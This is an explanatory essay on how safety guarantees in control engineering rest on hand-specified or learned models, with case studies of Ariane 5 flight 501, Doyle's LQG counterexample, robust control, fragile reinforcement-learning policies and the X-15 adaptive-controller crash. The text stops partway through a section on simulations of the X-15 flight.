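# Hand-specified and learned models as the basis of safety assurance

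## What a safety guarantee rests on

Safety assurance means showing, before a machine is used, that it will stay within acceptable limits. Engineers cannot test a rocket or a robot in every situation it will meet, so they reason from a model, a description of how the system behaves, and show that the machine will stay safe if the model is accurate. They can write the model from physics and engineering knowledge, estimate it from data, or combine the two. Control engineers, who design automatic steering and regulation, have decades of experience with all three approaches. Developers of AI systems now face the same choice, for systems whose behaviour comes almost entirely from data. With any of these approaches, the reasoning can be correct and the machine still unsafe, because it may behave differently from the model.

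### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off its path less than 40 seconds into the flight sequence, broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the hardware in which the failure originated was working properly. The launcher carried two inertial reference systems, one active and one on standby, to measure its attitude and motion. Both shut themselves down for the same reason, about a twentieth of a second apart.

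The software in each unit converted a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the launcher's horizontal velocity, from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On this flight the value exceeded that limit, and the conversion raised an error. The specification required the processor to stop after any error, so it stopped. The main computer then processed the unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the nozzles to full deflection to correct a deviation that had not happened. The launcher turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, and the aerodynamic loads tore it apart.

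The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The project partners had analysed the code for operations that might fail in this way and found seven variables at risk, including horizontal bias. They protected only four because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that the other three, including horizontal bias, had either physical limits or a large margin of safety. That was true for Ariane 4, where horizontal bias cannot reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

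The routine aligns the measuring platform while the rocket stands on the pad, and it served no purpose in flight. On earlier Arianes it kept running for 50 seconds so that a countdown halted in its last moments could resume quickly, a feature that the launch team used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need this feature, but the partners kept it so that the rockets could share common software. They also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units against it. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault.

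The guarantee behind the unprotected variable had three parts. One was a model connecting the rocket's path to the size of the variable. Another was an uncertainty set, the collection of possible systems that a guarantee must cover, which in this case meant the paths an Ariane 4 might fly. The last was an argument that every member of the set is safe. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, a control engineering textbook, define robustness in much the same way: a controller is robust with respect to some characteristic, such as stability, if the characteristic holds for every system in a given set. To call a controller robust without naming the set is to leave the claim unfinished. (Some AI safety researchers have proposed a similar trio for AI, made up of a world model, a specification and a verifier.)

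Ariane 5 was outside the set, and this was hard to notice because the set was not stated anywhere prominent. The board found no justification in the source code for leaving the variables unprotected, and no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study them. The partners had agreed on the assumption, but outside reviewers could not easily find it among so many documents. To address this, the board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the code about the values it will receive, and including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. The European Space Agency accepted all the board's recommendations. The measures in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) include switching off the alignment routine after lift-off and running real trajectories through the units' electronics.

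The standby unit's guarantee failed in a similar way. Two units in parallel help if faults strike at random, since a random fault in one leaves the other working. The board described a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. But both units shared a design error, which this approach did not cover, and the standby unit stopped first.

### Where models come from

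In control engineering, the plant is the machine to be controlled. A plant and the controller that reads its measurements and sets its inputs form a closed loop. Antsaklis explains in *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms* that engineers close the loop because they are uncertain about the plant and its surroundings. With a perfect model and no disturbances, they could work out every input in advance. Feedback makes up for many errors in a model, but a controller badly matched to the plant can amplify a deviation that would otherwise have been harmless.

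A hand-specified model is built from physics, engineering knowledge or rules, before anyone looks at operating data. Doyle and colleagues take the Keck telescope in Hawaii as an example. Its ten-metre mirror consists of 36 hexagonal segments, which a control system keeps aligned. Newton's laws supply the equations, measurements of mass and size supply the coefficients, and the designers assume each segment is rigid. No real segment is perfectly rigid, so any guarantee derived from the equations rests on an idealisation.

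A learned model takes its form or its parameter values from data. It can be anything from one fitted coefficient to a neural network. Doyle and colleagues imagine an engineer who knows nothing about a plant except recorded pairs of inputs and outputs. The engineer's model should at least be able to produce every recorded pair. Ideally it would cover everything the plant could do, but no finite number of experiments can establish that it does.

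Grey-box models combine the two: people specify the structure, and data fill in some parameters or one added term. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, uses an oven as a worked example. Newton's law of cooling fixes the form of the equation, in which temperature approaches that of the surroundings at a rate proportional to the gap. The constant of proportionality differs from oven to oven, and an experiment can supply it. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the general case as a sum,

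f(x, u) = f_n(x, u) + f_l(x, u),

where f predicts the next state of the system from its present state x and the input u. The term f_n is a nominal model from prior knowledge and f_l is a correction learned from data. Setting f_n to zero leaves a purely learned model.

Whatever its origin, the model will differ from the system that runs, a difference called model mismatch. In *Uncertainty and Robustness for SISO Systems*, Schuster (2023) makes the first step of robust design to describe this mismatch, or "clarify what we know about what we don't know". The designer then checks that the loop stays stable for every plant that fits the description. Sometimes the model's equations are right and only a parameter value is wrong. Johansson, in *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, distinguishes that case from unmodelled dynamics, behaviour that the model leaves out because engineers do not understand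 it or wanted a simpler model. Unmodelled dynamics are harder to deal with because no choice of parameters will reproduce them.

Learned models are also vulnerable to distribution shift, a change between the conditions in which engineers gathered the data and those in which the system runs. Hand-specified assumptions can fail in a very similar way, as they did in Ariane 5. Doyle and colleagues concede that a "leap of faith" from model to real system always remains, though good modelling makes it more manageable.

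### One number, known in two ways

A system with a single unknown number is enough to compare a designer's statement with an estimate from data. Let x(t) be the system's deviation from its target at time step t, and let

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t),

where u(t) is the controller's correction and a describes what the deviation does when left alone. If a is 1.2, an uncorrected deviation grows by a fifth at every step and is about six times as large after ten. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, u(t) = −k·x(t). Substituting gives

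x(t+1) = (a − k)·x(t),

so each step multiplies the deviation by a − k, and it dies out exactly when the absolute value of a − k is below 1. With k = 1.2, the loop is safe for every a between 0.2 and 2.2.

That calculation is the argument part of a guarantee, but it doesn't establish the actual value of a. Suppose a designer states that a lies between 1.0 and 1.4. Then the magnitude of a − k is at most 0.2, and each step cuts the deviation to a fifth or less. The designer attaches no probability to the statement. It rests on the designer's physics, the measurements behind it, and an expectation about how people will use the system. It could be false if the load is heavier than the designer expected or if the range was copied from an older machine.

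Now suppose that engineers estimate a from data and report 1.2 ± 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Every value in that interval keeps a − k within 0.1 of zero, so the data seem to support a better guarantee than the designer's statement does. To get the estimate, the engineers let small random disturbances act on the system, record the deviations, and choose the value of a that minimises the squared errors of one-step predictions. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) analyses this procedure for a system whose deviations shrink without control. When a is near 1.2, deviations grow, so the engineers need a provisional controller while they record. If its gain is 1.0, for example, they estimate the closed-loop number c = a − 1.0, which is about 0.2, and add 1.0 to get a.

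After a large number of steps T, the estimate scatters around the true value with a standard deviation of about √((1 − c²)/T). An interval of ± 0.1 at 95 per cent then takes roughly 370 steps, and halving its width takes four times as many. This formula is exact only in the limit of endless data. For a finite record, Tsiamis and colleagues give a bound of a different kind: the error reaches ε with probability at most δ once T exceeds both a start-up period and

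C · (1 − c²)/ε² · log(1/δ),

where C is a fixed constant. Extra confidence is cheap by this formula and extra precision is expensive. The drawback is that C is typically large, so the provable requirement can be far above 370.

The engineers chose the provisional gain of 1.0 before they had any data. This was a safety decision, because that gain keeps the system stable only if a lies between 0 and 2. They needed a reason to believe that a was within those limits, and the obvious source is the designer's range. In this example, the learned bound depends on a hand-specified one from the start.

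By construction, one such interval in twenty will miss the true value. The larger danger is that the statistical assumptions may be wrong. The procedure assumes that the system is linear, that the engineers measure its state without error, and that the disturbances are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve) and independent from one step to the next. Wind gusts tend to last, which violates the independence assumption. If half of each disturbance carried over into the next step, the estimate of a would absorb part of the gusts' effect and settle near 1.64 when the true value is 1.2. Collecting more data would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. And if the system changes after the experiment, the interval still describes the old system.

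There is also a failure that neither statement covers. Suppose someone installs a slower computer and each correction arrives one step late. The loop becomes

x(t+1) = a·x(t) − k·x(t−1).

The deviation is now a mixture of two components, each multiplied by its own fixed factor at every step, and the product of the two factors is k. With k = 1.2 at least one factor must exceed 1 in size, so deviations grow whatever the value of a. The designer's range and the confidence bound can both be true of a system that is running away. A gain of 0.5 would have kept the loop stable with or without the delay, for every a in the designer's range, at the price of slower correction. (How far a real system may depart from its model before the loop becomes unstable is its robustness margin.)

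Doyle and colleagues handle an uncertain delay by widening the uncertainty set until it contains the delayed plants. The wider set also contains plants that do not exist, and the controller must cope with those too, which can reduce performance. Engineers call such a design conservative. If a designer keeps widening the set, eventually no controller can cover it. This happens even in the example without delay, where a fixed gain must be greater than the largest possible a minus 1 and less than the smallest possible a plus 1, so no single gain works if the range of a is 2 or wider.

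### Prior knowledge and guarantees in learning-based control

Schoellig and colleagues compare ten families of learning-based control by the prior knowledge each needs and the guarantees it can provide. The table below is a shortened version of theirs, with the methods that need the least prior knowledge last. "Limits" are constraints the system must not violate, such as a maximum speed.

| Method | Prior knowledge it needs | Guarantees it can yield |
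|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | A linear form, or a list of functions to combine | Stability; respect for limits, in the worst case or with a stated probability |
| Neural-network model of the plant | The network's design; optionally, physical structure | Stability, from bounds on how sharply the network's output can change |
| Bayesian linear regression | Functions to combine, a prior distribution for their coefficients, a noise model | Respect for limits with a stated probability, or worst-case bounds; overconfident if the functions are wrong |
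| Gaussian processes | A prior mean, a kernel (a rule for how values at different points relate), a noise model | Respect for limits with a stated probability; stability and worst-case safety under further conditions |
| Controller computed directly from data | A linear plant that does not change over time, or a set of functions for a nonlinear one | Stability, with a computable region in which it holds |
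| Data-driven predictive control | A long enough planning horizon and suitable tuning | Stability, robustness and respect for limits |
| Imitation of an expert | A human expert, or a slower controller to copy | Respect for limits despite copying errors, through added margins or corrections |
| Bayesian optimisation of controller settings | The controller's structure; a prior for how performance varies with the settings | Whatever the structure provides; safe tuning within limits |
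| Model-based reinforcement learning | A reward and a definition of states and actions; optionally, structure in the model | Safety through added tools such as safety filters, or soft limits |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | A reward and a definition of states and actions; nothing about the dynamics | "None intrinsic" |

The middle column matters even for methods that calculate their own uncertainty. Schoellig and colleagues show this with a car on bumpy ground whose height follows a cosine wave. They fit two of the methods to noisy height measurements with a stretch missing. Bayesian linear regression predicted the missing stretch well when given periodic functions that matched the ground. A Gaussian process, which predicts a value together with an error band, was not given this information, and its band widened where data were missing, as it should. With the wrong functions or kernel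 settings, the methods could produce biased predictions with error bands that were too narrow. The bands depend on the prior assumptions, so they don't protect against mistakes in those assumptions.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. Model-free methods do this without a model of how the plant responds or an uncertainty set, which specifies the range of ways the plant might behave. The resulting controller may behave very well, but the method offers no intrinsic safety guarantee because there is no specified set of plant behaviours over which to prove the controller safe. The evidence consists of the trials themselves. A reward that penalises dangerous states encourages safe behaviour but does not ensure it.

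The tools that model-based reinforcement learning adds have requirements of their own, so I would not conclude from the table that it provides much more safety with hardly any more prior knowledge. A safety filter, for example, checks each proposed action against a model and replaces the dangerous ones. This check is reliable only if the model's errors are small enough or well enough bounded.

Even model-free learning often relies on a model, because engineers commonly train the controller in a simulator before running it on hardware. The controller then depends on the simulator's equations as the inertial units depended on the Ariane 4 trajectory. El Mabsout warns that controllers trained this way may fail on the real machine because its dynamics differ from the simulated ones.

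## A controller with no safety margin, designed and learned

How much a model error matters depends on the controller built on the model. Some controllers keep a plant stable even when its motors are twice as strong as in the model, while others fail when the motors are one per cent too strong. Even the best possible controller for a model can be this fragile. Control engineers learned this in the 1970s from linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control. Researchers have since found the same weakness in controllers that a computer learns by trial and error.

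### The regulator and the filter

LQG has two parts. One is the linear quadratic regulator, which assumes that sensors measure the plant's whole state, such as every position and speed. The designer writes linear equations for the plant and chooses a function to minimise, a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control inputs over time. A heavier weight on deviations produces a more forceful controller. Standard equations then give the fixed gains that minimise this function, and the control input is these gains times the state.

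Sensors rarely measure the whole state, and the Kalman filter estimates the rest. It runs a copy of the plant's equations alongside the plant, predicts each measurement, and corrects its estimate of the state in proportion to the prediction error. The designer specifies how strong the random disturbances and the sensor noise are, and these figures determine the size of the correction. LQG passes the filter's estimate to the regulator as if it were the measured state. If the equations are exact and the noise is Gaussian, no other controller has a lower average cost.

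Engineers describe a loop's tolerance for error with two numbers. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the plant's response to its input can strengthen or weaken before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees of a cycle at the frequency where a sine wave returns from one pass around the loop with its original amplitude. A stronger motor uses up gain margin, and a slower computer uses up phase margin. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) gives the typical flight control requirements as 6 decibels of gain margin, meaning the response can double or halve, and 45 degrees of phase margin.

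With the whole state measured, the regulator meets both requirements on any plant. Its gain can halve or grow without limit, and its phase can slip by 60 degrees. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, trace this robustness to an inequality that Kalman proved. For a plant with one input, let L(jω) be the complex number by which the loop multiplies a sine wave of frequency ω. The loop is on the edge of instability when L(jω) = −1, because the wave can then sustain itself. Kalman's inequality is

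|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1,

so L never comes closer than 1 to the dangerous point. Where L has size 1, the points 0, −1 and L form a triangle with two sides of length 1 and a third side at least as long, so the angle at 0 is at least 60 degrees. L also cannot cross the negative axis between −2 and 0. The gain would therefore have to fall by half before a crossing reached −1, and raising the gain only pushes the crossings further away.

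### Doyle's example

Safonov and Fan (1997) recall in *Editorial* that by 1975 LQG was disappointing the theorists who had expected the most from it. In one classified study, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft concluded that designers needed common sense to modify what the pure theory produced. LQG guaranteed a stable loop if the model was accurate enough, but the theory gave no way to specify how accurate it had to be. Researchers at MIT proved the regulator's gain and phase margins in 1975 and 1976, but did not settle whether the regulator and filter together had any.

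Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered the question with a counterexample. The paper's whole abstract is "There are none." The plant has two states, x₁ and x₂, and a sensor that measures only the first:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the control input, w is a random disturbance of strength σ, and v is sensor noise of strength 1. The number m is the true strength of the input, and the controller is designed as if m were exactly 1. The design minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so q sets how heavily deviations count.

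The optimal regulator multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects each estimate by d = 2 + √(4 + σ) times the prediction error. For the loop to be stable, m must satisfy two conditions:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·d·f > 0

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0

With q = σ = 60, both gains equal 10. The conditions become 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0 and 1 + 100(1 − m) > 0, so m must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the full stability test raises the lower limit to about 0.93. An input just over one per cent stronger than the designer assumed makes the loop unstable. If sensors measured both states, the same regulator gain of 10 would keep the plant stable for every m above 0.2.

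The loop has the least margin for slow signals. At zero frequency L is −100/101, so a one per cent stronger input brings it to −1. Kalman's inequality prevents the regulator alone from coming this close to −1, but it does not apply once the filter is in the loop. The filter computes the effect of each control action with m fixed at 1. When the real effect is larger, the filter corrects its estimates as if a disturbance had caused the difference, and the regulator then acts on the wrong estimates.

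Larger values of q and σ make the range smaller. The conditions require m to lie between 0.990 and 1.0001 at q = σ = 10,000, and between 0.999 and 1.000001 at q = σ = 1,000,000. As q and σ approach zero, f and d approach 4, so the tolerance for a stronger input never exceeds one part in 16, whatever the weights. Doyle pointed out that engineers often raised q and σ as an informal way to make a design less sensitive.

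Some plants that are stable without control also have LQG designs with vanishing margins, so this plant's instability is not essential to the result. Doyle concluded that LQG designers had to check the margins of every design individually. The proof that LQG is optimal remains correct, but it assumes an uncertainty set with only one member, the model itself.

### Designing for a stated set of errors

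Robust control, the remedy that control theorists developed, begins by enlarging that set. The new set might contain every plant within a fixed distance of the nominal model, as Lall (2001) describes in *LFTs and robustness*. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, notes that models are often accurate for slow signals and poor for fast ones, so one fixed distance is a crude description. Designers therefore state a limit W(ω) on the relative error at each frequency ω. A limit of 0.2, for example, means the plant's response may differ from the model's by up to 20 per cent.

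The small-gain condition tells them whether a given controller can cope with the whole set. Let T = L/(1 + L), calculated from the nominal model. A relative error Δ in the plant adds an extra signal, which travels round the loop and comes back multiplied by Δ·T, up to a sign. If that product is smaller than 1 in size at every frequency, the extra signal dies away. The loop is then stable for every error in the set, provided that

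|T(jω)|·W(ω) < 1 at every frequency.

LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* writes this as ‖TW‖∞ < 1, where the symbol on the left means the largest value over all frequencies.

In Doyle's design with both gains at 10, |T| is largest at zero frequency, where T is −100. The condition therefore guarantees stability only for relative errors below 1 per cent. A designer who knew the strength of the input to within 20 per cent would need |T| below 5 at every frequency.

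A much simpler controller achieves this on the same plant. It sets u to −10 times the rate of change of the measurement, smoothed over 0.05 time units. Its |T| peaks at about 1.26, so it tolerates any relative error below about 79 per cent. But it multiplies fast sensor noise by up to 200 on the way to the motor, whereas the LQG controller multiplies noise by at most about 11 at any frequency.

H-infinity design automates the search for a robust controller. The designer specifies W and similar limits for performance, and an algorithm searches for the controller that minimises the largest weighted response. LQG minimises an average cost under one model, whereas H-infinity design guards against the worst frequency and the worst error in the set. Safonov and Fan date the method to George Zames's work in 1981. It rests on the small-gain theorem, which dates from the 1960s but which control theorists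 mostly regarded as a curiosity for nonlinear systems until the mid-1970s.

The condition can be stricter than necessary. For Doyle's loop, it gives the exact limit for a stronger input, but it does not certify an input that is 5 per cent too weak, even though the loop would remain stable. The small-gain theorem uses only the size of an error and ignores its structure, such as whether it is confined to one actuator. *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis* (Lehtomaki, 1981) develops tests that use this structure and can certify larger errors.

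Lehtomaki also separated which errors a loop tolerates from whether those include the errors to expect in practice. Designers can answer the first question mathematically, but the second requires an understanding of the physics and of the simplifications in the model. An H-infinity guarantee is therefore only as good as the hand-specified W. Designers also cannot just make W very large, because they would have to give up performance for the added robustness. If a plant is already stable, the most robust option is no feedback at all, but then the controller does not correct disturbances.

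### Limits on every controller

For some plants, no choice of controller gives a comfortable margin. Stein (2003), in a lecture first given in 1989, explained why with a theorem by Hendrik Bode. Let S(jω) be the factor by which feedback shrinks or enlarges the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω, so that values below 1 are improvements. For any stabilising controller with realistic limits on its speed,

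∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π·p,

where p is the rate at which the uncontrolled plant diverges, or the sum of the rates if there are several. For a stable plant and controller the right-hand side is zero, so improvement at some frequencies requires an equal amount of deterioration at others. An unstable plant starts with a debt. People can feel this when they balance a stick on a hand, the example that Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, use to introduce robust control. A short stick falls faster than a long one, so p is larger, and a very short stick is impossible to balance.

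The limit affected a real aircraft, the X-29, a research plane with forward-swept wings that first flew in 1984. At some speeds its nose diverged at a rate of 6 per second. Stein judged that the hardware could follow commands reliably only up to about 40 radians per second. The designers wanted good control up to about 3. If the deterioration spreads as evenly as possible over the usable range, the peak value of S is

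exp((π·6 + 3)/40) ≈ 1.7.

A realisable version of this design had a phase margin of 35 degrees, short of the required 45. Several design teams argued at length before accepting that the limit was real. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification.

Grauer, an engineer at NASA, checked this calculation against detailed models of the aircraft. The figure of 40 was about right, but Stein had attributed it to the airframe's flexing and the computer's sampling rate. Grauer found that it came mainly from the interaction of the actuators and the control law. Considering the actuators alone would have given a figure of about 20 and a peak of 3, a much more pessimistic forecast. For the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft that also received lower robustness requirements, the same calculation was too optimistic. Bode's theorem holds for every controller, but choosing the bandwidth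 for the calculation requires a modelling judgement.

### The same weakness in a trained policy

A model-free reinforcement learner doesn't rely on an equation in which m is exactly 1. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such a learner avoids the problem on Doyle's plant. They converted the plant to time steps of 0.1 seconds, set q and σ to 1,000, and made the reward the negative of the LQG cost. The learner adjusted four numbers that define a controller, or policy. It took 100 steps from each of 30,000 random starting points, moving in the direction that improved the reward.

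The best learned policy had an LQG cost 8.3 per cent higher than the optimal controller's. It was stable for input gains between 0.9633 and 1.0109 times the nominal value, while the optimal controller was stable between 0.9802 and 1.0007. Its phase margin was a third of a degree, compared with 0.07 degrees for the optimal controller. The learned policy is slightly less fragile, but an input gain just over one per cent above nominal still makes its loop unstable.

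The fragility comes from the objective, which rewards good performance on one plant and does not measure performance on any other. A shortage of data cannot explain it. Venkataraman and Seiler computed the reward and its gradient exactly from the plant's equations, which gave their learner the equivalent of unlimited data, whereas an ordinary learner would estimate both from many runs. More searching would not have helped either, because the policy would have approached the LQG controller, which has even smaller margins.

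With margins this small, a policy trained on the real machine instead of a simulator can still fail when the machine wears or warms up. A manufacturer might also train a policy on one robot and install it on thousands of others, whose motors will differ by more than one per cent.

Adding more random disturbance during training does not fix this. In Doyle's example the margins shrink as the disturbance grows, as his formulas predict. A disturbance pushes the plant from outside but does not change how the plant responds to the controller, as a model error does. Venkataraman and Seiler propose varying the response itself. In each training run they multiply the control input by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b, so a policy that works only at the nominal strength earns poor rewards.

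The experiments used values of b from 0 to 0.4, with 20 trials at each level. The measure of robustness was the disk margin, a single number that covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase and equals 1 when there is no tolerance. Both the margin and the cost on the nominal plant rose as b increased. The results were similar for a simplified flexible aircraft model, where the LQG controller had a disk margin of only 1.0091. Policies trained on the aircraft model without perturbations had margins between 1.0131 and 1.31, so training can produce a fairly robust policy by luck.

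The limit b is a hand-specified uncertainty set, which somebody has to choose from knowledge of the machine. The guarantee is also weaker than the one from H-infinity design, because training improves the average reward over sampled perturbations, and the higher margins were found by experiment rather than proved. Venkataraman and Seiler measured the margins using the plant's equations, which the learner did not have, although they note that engineers can also estimate margins from data.

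### How fragility raises the need for data

A different approach is to learn a model, together with a bound on its error, and use the bound as the uncertainty set for a robust design. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (2020) shows how much data is enough for the resulting controller to stabilise the true plant with high probability. This is an upper bound on the data needed, and it leaves open whether a better algorithm could need much less.

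Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, prove a limit on every such algorithm. In their setting, engineers record N separate runs of a linear plant while some exploratory controller drives it. An algorithm of any kind then turns the recordings into a fixed linear controller. (Controllers that adapt in flight are outside the theorem.) The excess cost is the amount by which this controller's average cost exceeds that of the best controller for the true plant. When one number θ is unknown, the theorem states that for large enough N the expected excess cost is at least

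H / (4·N·F)

for some plant very close to the one under study. The theorem has to cover neighbouring plants because an algorithm could otherwise ignore the data and happen to return the right controller.

H is the Hessian, a second derivative that measures how steeply the cost rises when a designer builds the optimal controller for a slightly wrong value of θ. F is the Fisher information, which measures how much information about θ one run contains. F depends on the exploratory controller as well as the plant.

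The formula can be understood through the most obvious learning method, in which engineers estimate θ and then design the LQG controller as if the estimate were exact. For a small error e in the estimate, the excess cost is about ½·H·e². With many runs, e² averages about 1/(N·F), so the average excess cost is about H/(2·N·F), which is within a factor of two of the lower bound. Once data are plentiful, therefore, no algorithm can do much better, including the common reinforcement learning practice of giving the policy a stack of recent measurements to make up for the unmeasured states.

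The size of H connects the theorem to Doyle's example. Lee and colleagues study a similar plant in discrete time, in which the unknown θ is the strength of the input, the same quantity as Doyle's m. They use σ for something else, the strength of the sensor noise and also the weight on control effort. A small σ therefore allows forceful control, as a large q and a large σ do in Doyle's notation. As σ shrinks, H grows in proportion to 1/σ^1.5, and with a fixed exploratory controller F settles at a constant. The excess cost is then proportional to

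1/(N·σ^1.5).

If σ is reduced by a factor of 100, the learner needs 1,000 times as many runs to reach the same excess cost. As σ shrinks, the optimal controller becomes so aggressive that a tiny error in θ spoils it, even though the sensor is better and the optimal controller's cost stays finite. Measuring the whole state does not solve the problem in discrete time, where the regulator's guaranteed margins no longer hold. For this plant, a regulator that measures both states tolerates an increase in gain of less than about 2√σ.

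Lee and colleagues call this example contrived, but they find similar behaviour in more familiar plants. Some plants first move the wrong way when their input changes, which makes them fragile under any controller. In one such example, the excess cost from learning can grow without limit even relative to the cost of optimal control, which is already large.

In another example, as the sensor setting increases, the sensor measures more of a part of the state whose equation does not contain θ. H grows, F falls, and the number of runs needed grows with the cube of the setting. Adding strong random inputs during the recordings raised F nearly a thousandfold, but F still fell towards zero as the setting increased. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a different sensor before they collect data.

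Recordings made under a near-optimal controller can also be useless for learning. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which θ affects both how the plant moves by itself and how it responds to its input. The two effects cancel under a particular fixed feedback, so a small change in θ does not affect the recordings. F is then zero, and the engineers must add random inputs to learn anything about θ. These inputs make the machine behave worse for a while, which is a risk if it can hurt people.

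All of these bounds assume that the model's form is right. Lee and colleagues also consider a designer who sets the strength of the input by hand at 1 + ε, when it is really 1, and estimates another parameter from data. In their example, the estimate converges to the right value, but the error in the input strength remains and adds about ε²·H to the loss for small ε. This amount does not depend on N, so collecting more data does not reduce it, and H can be arbitrarily large. This is Doyle's counterexample inside a learning problem, with a small error in the hand-specified number.

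## The X-15 crash and controllers that adapt in operation

An adaptive controller changes its own gains while the machine runs, so it seems to need much less prior knowledge than one with fixed gains. The X-15 was an early and severe test of this idea. NASA and the US Air Force flew this rocket plane 199 times between 1959 and 1968, releasing it from a B-52 bomber at 45,000 feet. It could climb above 350,000 feet, where its control surfaces had almost no air to push against. At lower altitudes, the same surfaces could be extremely powerful, so no single gain suited the whole flight.

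### How the MH-96 set its gains

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the MH-96, the adaptive controller on the X-15-3. The other two X-15s had conventional controllers. In the MH-96, a small electronic model converted the pilot's stick movements into a desired rate of rotation. The model was a simple lag, with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The MH-96 multiplied the difference between the desired and actual rates by a gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly. With a high enough gain, the aircraft would follow the model closely whatever its aerodynamics.

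Too high a gain makes the control loop oscillate, and the gain at which this begins is called the critical gain. A component called the gain changer raised the gain until a slight oscillation appeared, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. In thin air the gain rose to its maximum, and it was supposed to fall as the aircraft descended and the control surfaces became more effective.

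This worked well for most of the programme. NASA found that the designers had not needed to know the aerodynamics accurately. Handling did not suffer even when a coating made one side of the tail an inch thicker than the other. Pilots preferred the MH-96 to the fixed-gain system outside the atmosphere and during re-entry.

But the gain changer relied on a hand-specified assumption that oscillation in a certain frequency band would indicate when the gain was too high. Electrical noise and abrupt pilot commands could lower the gain when it should have stayed high. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation. The gain then rose past its critical value, and the oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled both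 pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all their available movement.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams's X-15 dropped from the B-52 at 10:30:07. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of what followed. A minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe on the wing tip began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. NASA's management had not required environmental tests of equipment that it did not consider critical to flight. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and the instruments, and at 10:32:28 Adams reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers.

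During the climb, Adams rocked the wings further than planned for an experiment, and the nose began to drift right. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the aircraft was 15 degrees off its heading at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. Adams then took direct control of the small rockets that steered it in thin air. His attitude indicator was in a seldom-used mode, and the evidence suggests he responded as if it were in the normal one. The drift resumed, and within 30 seconds the aircraft was descending at right angles to its flight path. Ground controllers had no display of the aircraft's heading and told him he was in "real good shape". At 230,000 feet, the aircraft entered a spin while travelling at five times the speed of sound.

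The aircraft came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving steeply, but high enough that Adams still had a good chance of landing. At 10:34:37 the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The air was getting denser, so the pitch gain needed to fall, but the oscillation prevented the gain changer from reducing it. This could happen because, according to NASA's 1971 account of saturation, a saturated signal can hide the oscillation that should bring the gain down. With the actuators at their limit, the controller could no longer damp the aircraft's motion. The loads exceeded 15 g, and the aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, killing Adams.

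The accident board concluded that Adams let the aircraft drift because he was distracted, misread his display and possibly had vertigo. It also concluded that the electrical disturbance degraded control and added to his workload, and that the MH-96 caused the break-up. Barshi and colleagues agree about the break-up but consider disorientation speculative. They found no evidence that it affected his flying during the climb or the experiments. They also conclude that Adams forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he took direct control, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

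The Edwards Air Force Base photograph caption *X-15 in flight* cites a NASA report that attributes the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". The controller, the MH-96, is at best part of the explanation, because the spin began more than half a minute before the controller's final oscillation. The spin followed an electrical fault and a series of misunderstandings in the cockpit and on the ground.

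### What the simulations add

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They reconstructed the flight in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper, and returned to it in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). In the 2008 simulation, the right-hand tail surface loses 80 per cent of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight. The aircraft drifts to about 15 degrees off its heading, departs from its path near the peak and spins, and its adaptive gains oscillate. The simulation does not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

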